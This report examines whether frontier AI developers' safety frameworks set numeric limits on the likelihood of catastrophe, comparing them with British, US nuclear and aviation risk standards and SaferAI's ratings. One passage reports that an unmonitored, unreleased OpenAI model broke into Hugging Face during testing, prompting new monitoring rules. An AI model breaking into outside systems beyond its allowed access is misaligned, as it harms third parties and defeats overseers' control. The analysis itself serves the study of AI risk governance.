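# Do frontier AI safety policies say how likely a catastrophe may be? The missing numeric limits on likelihood, 2024 to 2026

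## What is a numeric limit on likelihood, and where do other industries use one?

Companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety frameworks, which set out how they identify, judge and reduce the catastrophic risks those models could pose. The frameworks promise to keep such risk "acceptable" or "low". Regulators of nuclear reactors, airliners and chemical plants use similar words, but over several decades they have tied numbers to them, such as 1 in 10,000 a year. Such a number is a numeric limit on likelihood. Unlike the word "acceptable" alone, it specifies how probable a harm may be before somebody has to act.

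### Risk and expected loss

ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as harms. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it more narrowly as the probability of harm to people combined with the severity of that harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give the safety definition priority for frontier AI because they see protecting human life as the main aim.

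The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. Expected loss is the sum, over every harm that might happen, of its probability times its size:

expected loss = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + … + (pₙ × Lₙ)

Expected loss is p × L, where p is the probability of a harm in some period, usually a year, and L is the loss if it happens, in deaths or dollars. If an accident would kill 1,000 people and its probability is 1 in 100 a year, the expected loss is 10 deaths a year. At 1 in a million, it is 0.001 deaths a year. The severity is the same in both cases, but the expected loss differs by a factor of 10,000. Someone who knows only that the accident would kill 1,000 people cannot tell whether its expected loss is higher than that of a machine that kills one worker every year.

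Some regulators don't judge a risk only by multiplying its likelihood by its severity. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, argues in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that society rejects certain hazards because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Taken literally, that is a likelihood limit of zero. Such a limit is hard to apply because almost any large undertaking has some minute chance of ending in disaster, and somebody still has to decide which remote chances to take seriously.

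A risk tolerance is the most risk that an organisation or regulator says it will accept. It becomes a numeric likelihood tolerance when it includes a number for probability, frequency or expected loss. For example, the rule "No member of the public may face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year" limits the probability of harm in a given period. "An explosion of this size may happen no more than once in 5,000 years" limits frequency. "This site may cause no more than 0.01 deaths a year on average" limits expected loss.

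For rare events, probability and frequency are almost the same number. If accidents happen at random at an average rate of f a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−f). At a rate of 1 in 5,000 a year, the two figures agree to three decimal places of a percent. At a rate of two a year they differ widely, because the probability is about 86% and can never exceed 100%. Expected loss leaves out more information, since it doesn't show how often accidents happen or how many people each one kills. An expected loss of 0.01 deaths a year could describe a plant that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years or a plant that kills one person every century.

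### Four things that resemble a likelihood limit

A risk estimate is a judgment of how large a risk is, while a tolerance is a decision about how large it may be, so the estimate can change without changing the tolerance. For example, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reported that British construction workers died at a rate of 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000, when its upper limit on a worker's risk of death was 1 in 1,000 a year.

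A severity anchor is a number for how bad a harm must be to count. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a "catastrophic" failure as one that would cause multiple fatalities, meaning two or more. This definition lets an engineer sort failures by their effects, but it doesn't by itself specify how rare the worst ones must be.

Capability thresholds, which are specific to AI, mark a level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards. In its issue brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. The threshold does not account for the chance that somebody would obtain those instructions, follow them and succeed, so the Forum calls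 capability an indirect proxy for risk.

Benchmark score cutoffs are even further from a limit on likelihood. Suppose a developer requires extra protections for any model that correctly answers more than 80% of the questions on a virology test. The 80% is a share of correct answers, not the probability of an epidemic, which could be almost anything whether a model scores above or below the cutoff.

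### Workplaces and chemical plants in Britain

HSE sorts risks into three regions. It rules out activities in the unacceptable region, whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow them. It permits activities in the tolerable region if the operator keeps the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable. It usually requires no further action to reduce risks in the broadly acceptable region. HSE has set numeric boundaries between these regions for risks of death.

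For workers, the upper boundary is an individual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE took this figure from its earlier work on nuclear power stations and describes it as the edge of "what could be just tolerable for any substantial category of workers". A worker exposed to that risk throughout a 40-year career would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. For members of the public who are put at risk for a wider benefit to society, the upper boundary is 1 in 10,000 a year. The lower boundary is 1 in a million a year for both workers and the public.

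HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people, and proposes to treat the risk of a single accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is "more than one in five thousand per annum". This limit comes from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risks there, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit burst dams or crowded stadiums.

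One can extend the criterion to other death tolls. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered chemical sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). It assumed that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, from 1 in 50,000 a year for 500 or more deaths to 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 or more. By that standard, the accident with 1,000 deaths is a thousand times too frequent at 1 in 100 a year, and ten times rarer than required at 1 in a million. The guidance also used an expected-loss measure, "Potential Loss of Life", with its own boundary values, which inspectors were to treat as indications because the inputs were so uncertain.

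None of these figures is law, and HSE calls them "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense". The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets the binding duty, which is to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, with no numeric limit. According to the withdrawn HSE guidance, the larger chemical sites showed compliance in a safety report. The operator first had to show that it followed good practice. If its risks lay in the tolerable region, it then had to answer two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator could give cost as its answer to the second question only if the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

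That last test uses expected loss. The guidance valued preventing one statistical death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentioned a suggested multiplier of up to 10 for risks close to the limit. With the full multiplier, a safety measure that would avert 0.1 expected deaths over the life of a plant might justify spending up to £1.65 million.

HSE said its limits "rarely bite", because most British industries do far better and because public concern usually forces action first. Even in agriculture, the most dangerous of the sectors it listed for 1999/2000, the death rate was 1 in 12,984. HSE also did not enforce risk reduction where the only problem was the chance of a multiple-death accident. It expected more quantitative analysis as a site came closer to the limit, but full analysis was the exception, and HSE noted that operators had been reluctant to pay for it. The figures influenced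 planning advice more. HSE advised against most significant housing developments near chemical plants if the individual risk exceeded 10 in a million a year, since refusing permission costs much less than altering a plant next to existing houses.

### Nuclear reactors in the United States

Nuclear regulators needed a way to estimate accident probabilities before they could limit them. They adopted probabilistic risk assessment, which *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces to the Apollo space programme. Analysts map the sequences of events that could end in an accident and estimate the likelihood and severity of each. In a reactor study, they look for sequences that lead to core damage. The method has a troubled history in both reactors and spaceflight.

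The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates American reactors. In the first decades of civilian nuclear regulation, there was no stated answer to the question of how safe is safe enough, according to the NRC's August 2025 staff history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. No method for quantifying the safety of the common reactor type existed until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. In 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards recommended numeric goals. The committee conceded that engineering judgment would often be the only or main basis for a decision, but thought numbers would give that judgment a yardstick.

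The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety policy in 1986. The policy states two goals in words, including that people near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and supports them with two numeric objectives. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident "should not exceed one-tenth of one percent" of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should stay below the same fraction of their cancer risk from all other causes. Both limits are relative, so their absolute values depend on people's other risks. Industry guidance for newer reactor designs, which the NRC endorsed with clarifications in 2020, converts them into absolute limits per plant-year of 5 in 10 million for early death and 2 in a million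 for fatal cancer.

The best-known nuclear figure, a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor-year, is in neither the goals nor the objectives. A 1983 trial version of the policy included a design objective that the likelihood of an accident that melts much of the core "should normally be less than one in 10,000" for each year a reactor runs. The Commission dropped that objective from the final text. In 1990 it wrote that a core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year "appears to be a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules on accident prevention, but that such benchmarks were "not to be imposed as requirements themselves". It also considered risk estimates still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. In 2001 the Commission declined to issue a revised policy that would have included the core damage figure, and as the NRC history records, the 1986 statement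 still stands unchanged.

A power company therefore obtains a licence by complying with the NRC's detailed regulations, which the NRC presumes is enough to protect the public adequately, and does not have to prove that its reactor meets 1 in 10,000. The NRC uses the number when it considers imposing a new requirement on existing plants, and counts a cut in core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 or more as clearly substantial. It also uses the number when an operator wants to change the terms of its licence. If the plant's estimated frequency is above the benchmark, the NRC expects the change not to increase the risk. NRC staff wrote in 2000 that the policy "was not a regulation, but influenced various regulatory actions". The benchmark is also less strict than it may sound, because among 100 reactors exactly at 1 in 10,000 a year, one would suffer core damage about once a century.

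Part 53 is a newer route for nuclear licensing. In *Navigating Nuclear: What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*, the law firm K&L Gates (2026) explains that applicants propose their own risk metrics and performance objectives, and that probabilistic risk assessment is central to their case for safety. A regulator can therefore require a company to name a standard for risk without choosing that standard for it.

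### Airliners

Aviation has the strictest-looking figure, one in a billion per flight hour, but here too the binding rule uses words. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the regulation, with effect from 26 September 2024. Manufacturers of large passenger aircraft must assess how their systems could fail, and catastrophic failure conditions must be "extremely improbable", meaning that none is anticipated during the total operational life of all airplanes of that type. The number is in the accompanying guidance, where the FAA translates the phrase as an average probability per flight hour "on the order of 1 x 10⁻⁹ or less". The guidance states that its contents "do not have the force and effect of law", and a manufacturer may propose another way of showing compliance.

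The figure applies to each failure condition separately, so the total risk it permits is much higher. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure comes from an overall objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. A typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and dividing the objective equally among them gives a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, it would fly 90 million hours in all. A single failure condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.09 times in those hours, which fits the verbal definition. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would be expected to suffer about nine catastrophic failures.

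To show compliance, the manufacturer lists the ways its systems could fail, classifies each by its effects, and demonstrates that no single failure leads to a catastrophe. For combinations of failures, it normally also calculates their probability and justifies its assumptions and data. Under the FAA's approach, a result within a factor of three of the target can count as "on the order of" it. The FAA treats meeting the target as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence", which engineering judgment has to support.

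The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment from this probability analysis because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine how likely a given scenario is. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for that equipment instead.

The Frontier Model Forum cites aviation as a field where numeric limits have worked, and attributes their success to empirical data and well-understood failure modes. The comparison is fair but omits the legal status of the limits. The British, American nuclear and aviation figures are all published guidelines, subordinate to a duty stated in words. An AI developer following these precedents could publish a likelihood figure as a benchmark for its own decisions without promising to treat it as a binding limit.

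A numeric limit on likelihood would naturally belong in a safety framework, where a developer sets out in advance how it will look for severe risks, which findings will trigger more testing or stronger safeguards, and when it will hold a model back. Many developers pledged at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish one. Capability thresholds became the most common trigger, and from 2025 the language of risk management also became more prominent. Meta's framework of February 2025 starts with outcomes the company considers intolerable and works back to the ways a model could help cause them. The Frontier Model Forum says the purpose of frameworks is to keep risks "within tolerable levels", and its list of possible thresholds includes a "risk threshold", which combines a probability estimate with a magnitude of harm. The Forum grants that this type has the most direct link to effects on society,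 but it considers risk thresholds "currently challenging to implement" and recommends capability thresholds as a workable compromise while risk estimates remain uncertain.

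## Do developers' safety frameworks state an acceptable probability, frequency or expected loss?

Anthropic and OpenAI do not give a number for the acceptable likelihood of a catastrophe in the main text of their safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a "strong argument" that people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), comes closest to an exception. It says that the company estimates the probability of harm, but not how high that probability may be.

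The findings on Anthropic and OpenAI come from searching these three texts for percentages and for "probability", "likelihood", "per year" and "expected", and from reading the passages on which risks each company accepts. Anthropic's policy contains neither "probability" nor "likelihood", and its only percentage is 1% of computing power, in a note about a testing rule that Anthropic dropped in 2024. OpenAI uses both words but gives no figure for either.

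The evidence on other developers is less direct. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Besides Anthropic and OpenAI, they are Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it assessed below 25% for defining risk tolerances, and noted that their thresholds often rest on subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable". These findings make a numeric limit in the other ten frameworks unlikely but don't rule one out.

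| Document | Words that define acceptable risk | Number for severity | Number for likelihood | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | A "strong argument" that actors will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm; risks "justified by corresponding benefits" | None (for novel weapons, harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse) | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
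| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None in the main text | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Residual risk "within acceptable levels" | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | None | As above; the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk for EU purposes |

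### Anthropic's move from "acceptable levels" to a "strong argument"

In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, repeated that promise and explained it by pairing capability thresholds with required safeguards. For example, a model reached one threshold if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such a model needed protections that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that could stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

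Anthropic wrote that it intended these safeguards to reduce risk to acceptable levels. In practice, a risk counted as acceptable once the prescribed safeguards were in place. An outsider could check whether Anthropic had installed them but had no separate standard for judging whether they were strong enough. HSE, by contrast, can also compare the remaining risk at British chemical plants with its published figures.

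Version 2.2 did set numbers for when to look for a dangerous capability. Anthropic would test a model comprehensively if its effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, was at least four times that of the last model tested this way, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. As an early warning of dangerous autonomy, Anthropic would also check whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. But after the testing, Anthropic had to judge only whether a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold, so a reader cannot tell whether a 10% chance of having missed a dangerous capability would have been acceptable.

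Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy included a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the point at which they might become dangerous. The company removed the figure because, it said, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic also disclosed on its policy web page that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on rough predictions instead. It thought this posed minimal risk for the time being, but added that "in the future, quantitative predictions may become necessary".

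Capability thresholds also became harder to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. In the accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

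Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. Anthropic no longer promises to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers do, because it now regards catastrophic risk as a collective problem for the industry. It separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for all frontier developers. The recommendations describe what it would take to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low" and specify what a developer should be able to argue for each capability threshold.

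The weapons threshold from 2025 remains, but it is narrower and covers chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A developer whose model reaches it should make a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, either by using its products or by stealing the weights. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to design novel weapons, the argument has to cover well-funded and well-staffed groups too. Anthropic has in mind here weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

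Anthropic's policy says that the developer of AI systems that organisations rely on heavily and give access to sensitive assets should argue that the systems will not commit sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe. This is the most explicitly probabilistic wording in the policy. It treats a change in odds as the harm to be limited, and that change could occur years before anyone is hurt and might never be noticed. Anthropic does not state the starting odds or how large an increase would count as substantial.

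The requirements are strictest once AI can automate the work of large research teams. The argument must then cover both groups backed by the most capable states and malicious employees, up to and including the chief executive. It must also show that the models are "unlikely to autonomously cause catastrophic harm".

The standard's legal and practical force weakened when its wording changed. The 2025 text committed Anthropic not to proceed without adequate safeguards, although it was unclear exactly what that required. In the 2026 text, Anthropic says it expects to meet its recommendations on the first weapons threshold and on sabotage but cannot guarantee it, and that it cannot commit unilaterally to following the recommendations as a whole.

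Anthropic says it favors arguments over fixed requirements because a list of controls for future models proved "overly rigid". It acknowledges that under this approach, developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. To address this, it would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. They could apply a numeric limit, but Anthropic does not propose one.

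Anthropic's current policy is most precise where it defines the threshold for automated research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The threshold also applies if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, if models normally improve ninefold in a year on its measure of effective scale, doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement, which is two years' progress in one. Anthropic had to revise even this definition in April and July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

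Anthropic decides whether to accept a risk through the risk reports it promises to publish every three to six months. For each threat, staff analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and the report must explain whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. A report must have independent external review if it covers a model at the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information.

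Unlike HSE's scheme, Anthropic's policy sets no upper limit on risk. A very large benefit could in principle justify a risk of any size, and the people who weigh the benefit against the risk run the company that would build the model. Anthropic has said that its risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy does not require them to express that risk as a probability. A probability in a report would also be only an estimate of the risk unless the company stated the highest probability it would accept.

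Anthropic has a separate document for legal compliance. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Anthropic's announcement describes a tiered system for evaluating what models can do in areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it gives no probability. One might still look for extra numbers in the compliance framework, since Anthropic's main policy uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to separate documents. Those definitions would most naturally add figures for severity.

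### What "significantly more likely" leaves open

Let p₀ be the chance that a person or group causes a catastrophe in a given year without the model, and p₁ the chance with it. Anthropic's standard requires that p₁ not be significantly higher than p₀. "Significantly" could refer to the ratio p₁/p₀ or to the difference p₁ − p₀, and an increase can be large by one measure and small by the other.

Suppose a model raises one group's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, and a more capable group's chance from 1% to 1.5%. The first group's chance becomes ten times as high, but rises by only 9 in a million. The second group's chance rises by only half, yet that increase is more than 500 times as large in absolute terms. A developer would worry about the first group if it looked at ratios and the second if it looked at expected loss.

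The standard also leaves open whether to judge users one at a time or together. Suppose a million people with the relevant background can use a model, and it raises each person's annual chance of causing a catastrophe by one in a billion. Few people would call that increase significant for an individual, but across all the users it adds an average of one catastrophe every thousand years. This hypothetical rate is five times HSE's limit of one in 5,000 years for an industrial accident that kills at least 50 people, and a catastrophe could kill far more.

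A relative standard has an advantage over the old wording, "acceptable levels", because it suggests something researchers can measure. They can give one group access to a model, withhold it from another, and compare how well the groups perform parts of a dangerous task. This gives direct evidence of whether the model makes people more capable, though success at a laboratory task is several steps away from a completed attack.

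### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI defines severity more exactly than Anthropic does. Its *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks a capability if it can identify a plausible causal path to such harm, measure the capability, and show that the harm would be new and either immediate or irreversible. "Plausible" here means only that a path exists, so a path would qualify whether its chance of leading to disaster was one in ten or one in ten million.

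OpenAI has two levels of capability threshold, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new route without precedent. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI describes the danger as a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks. Likelihood and frequency are the right quantities for a numeric limit, but OpenAI gives neither the present frequency nor the increase it would accept.

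OpenAI begins testing with automated evaluations and has set scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the results with other evidence and reaches a "holistic judgment". If the model is over the threshold, staff list the ways severe harm could occur, match safeguards to each, and decide how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. They also assess the residual risk. The advisory group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee provides oversight.

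The required efficacy level could well be a number, but it would limit how often a safeguard fails rather than how likely harm is. Suppose a filter must block 99% of attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model. If attempts succeed or fail independently, somebody who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once, and that rises to over 99% with 500 tries. The probability of a catastrophe also depends on how many people try and on whether they can carry out the instructions.

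At the last step, the Safety Advisory Group must be "confident" that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. How confident the group must be and how low the risk must be are separate choices. The group could be 95% sure that the annual risk is below 1 in 1,000, or 60% sure that it is below 1 in a million, and the framework does not state which would be better grounds for release.

OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements, including those of California and the European Union. The older *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation, but the new document gives probability a larger role. OpenAI says it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also considers the "scale and probability of harm" when deciding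 whether to accept residual risk. If that risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI withholds the model until further safeguards have reduced the risk sufficiently.

These are the elements of a numeric tolerance, but they have no numbers attached. Where it considers this practicable, OpenAI estimates risk by assigning a model to one of several capability tiers. In the cyber category, a Tier 2 model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI says the cyber tiers incorporate "risk estimates and other suitable metrics", but the published descriptions contain no estimate.

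OpenAI also promises "appropriate safety margins". In engineering, a margin is usually a measurable quantity, such as the difference between the load a beam can carry and the load it will bear. OpenAI's example is a different kind of precaution: treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule that out. This is a sensible response to uncertainty about capability, but it does not show how much risk remains once the safeguards for that threshold are in place.

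The newer document also sets a much lower threshold for severity, perhaps because OpenAI wrote it to satisfy regulators. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the older one refers to thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. By coincidence, HSE's criterion for major industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it limits how often they may happen, and OpenAI's framework does not.

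Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI has since begun rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* for two reasons. One of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and there was early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI also gives the second reason in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

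Constantin reported that, under the new monitoring rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, using about 20% more computing. Neither figure limits the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke out because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Any policy that ties safeguards to an assessment of capability can fail in this way, because the assessment can be wrong. A limit on the overall probability of catastrophe would have to include the chance of that mistake.

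On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. It used the existing definition, which covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspired to make this documentation a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. It doubted that a safety case could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices, but by early December 2026 it appears not to have published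 a replacement for the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework centres on critical capability levels, its version of capability thresholds. When it introduced version 3 in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that its risk assessments include a systematic search for risks, an analysis of what a model can do, and "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", and that the framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in certain areas.

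Google DeepMind requires an explicit determination that a risk is acceptable, rather than automatically accepting every model below a threshold. Somebody therefore has to decide, and presumably has to give reasons. But Google DeepMind gives no figure for "acceptable", so a committee can call a risk acceptable without a prior limit on its probability. The FAA dealt with the same problem in the phrase "extremely improbable" by publishing a number in its guidance.

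xAI's framework has numeric cutoffs on benchmarks, which measure how a model behaves on a fixed set of test questions. The chance of harm also depends on who uses the model outside the test, what they attempt and whether they succeed.

### Why a rank from 1 to 5 is not a probability

A policy can use a risk matrix to score likelihood without limiting the probability of anything. The assessor typically ranks likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain), ranks severity from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two. The policy might then prohibit anything with a score above 12. Such a policy would turn up in a search for likelihood limits because it contains a number and the word "likelihood".

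The ranks only put likelihoods in order. An event ranked 4 is more likely than one ranked 2, but it could be twice, a hundred or ten thousand times as likely. Two assessors can also give the same event different ranks because they understand "rare" differently, or give it the same rank while disagreeing greatly about its probability.

Multiplication makes matters worse. Suppose that likelihood runs from 1 in 100,000 a year at rank 1 to 1 in 10 at rank 5, with each step ten times as likely as the one before. Severity runs from one death at rank 1 to 10,000 at rank 5, again in steps of ten. Now compare a rare catastrophe with a moderate accident:

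| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophe | Rank 1: 1 in 100,000 a year | Rank 5: 10,000 deaths | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.1 deaths a year |
| Moderate accident | Rank 3: 1 in 1,000 a year | Rank 3: 100 deaths | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.1 deaths a year |

The expected loss is identical, but the accident's score is almost twice as high, so a company that prioritized by score would deal with the accident first. This scale is biased against the events that frontier safety frameworks exist to prevent, which combine very low likelihood with very high severity.

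OpenAI's three tiers and its High and Critical levels are also ranks, but they rank models by capability. They indicate probability less directly than a likelihood score does, because a Tier 3 model with strong safeguards could pose less risk than a Tier 2 model that anyone can download and modify.

A scoring scheme sets a likelihood limit if the developer defines the ranks in numbers and says which ranks it will not accept. For example, a developer could define rank 3 as a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, and commit not to deploy a model that ranks 3 or higher for an event that could kill 1,000 people. This limit would be coarse, since each rank covers a tenfold range, but an outside reviewer could check the developer's estimate against it.

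## What do outside raters find?

SaferAI, a non-profit that researches AI risk management, read all twelve frameworks and found no numeric limit on likelihood in any of them. Its December 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, is the most detailed outside reading so far. SaferAI reserved part of its score for a risk tolerance stated entirely in numbers, and all twelve companies got zero for it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, reviewed five of the frameworks in 2026, three of them in newer versions, and quoted no acceptable probability from any of them.

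### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI checked each framework against 65 criteria, making 780 judgments in total. It adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and calls them an aspirational benchmark rather than a description of what AI companies can do today. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

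Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% to 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the matter, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 50% if it addresses it with important gaps. One researcher first scored three of the groups, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. SaferAI published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, with quotations from the frameworks, so readers can look up the passage behind a score.

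Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored highest in analysis and evaluation, the group that includes risk tolerance, with 28%.

### From a described harm to a numeric limit

Most of the risk tolerance score (80%) depends on how a company defines its tolerance. The rest depends on how the company arrived at it, for example whether it consulted the public or regulators, and whether it justified accepting more risk than other industries do. The definition part has three equally weighted criteria, each more demanding than the last:

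- **Verbal:** the framework sets out the most risk the company will accept in each area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A described scenario is enough.
- **Partly numeric:** the framework attaches a probability to each scenario.
- **Fully numeric:** the framework gives numbers for both probability and severity.

SaferAI's example of a fully numeric tolerance is a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. SaferAI calls this a product of probability and severity, but it is a pair of numbers and does not cap expected loss. A 0.9% annual chance of $600 million in damage would satisfy it, with an expected loss of $5.4 million a year. So would a 0.9% annual chance of $6 trillion in damage, with an expected loss 10,000 times as large. To control expected loss, a tolerance of this form needs several limits, one for each size of disaster. HSE's withdrawn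 guidance on chemical sites worked this way, with lower frequencies for higher death tolls.

| Company | Verbal | Partly numeric | Fully numeric | Risk tolerance score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 16% | 33% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 20% |
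| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 18% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 9% | 11% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% |

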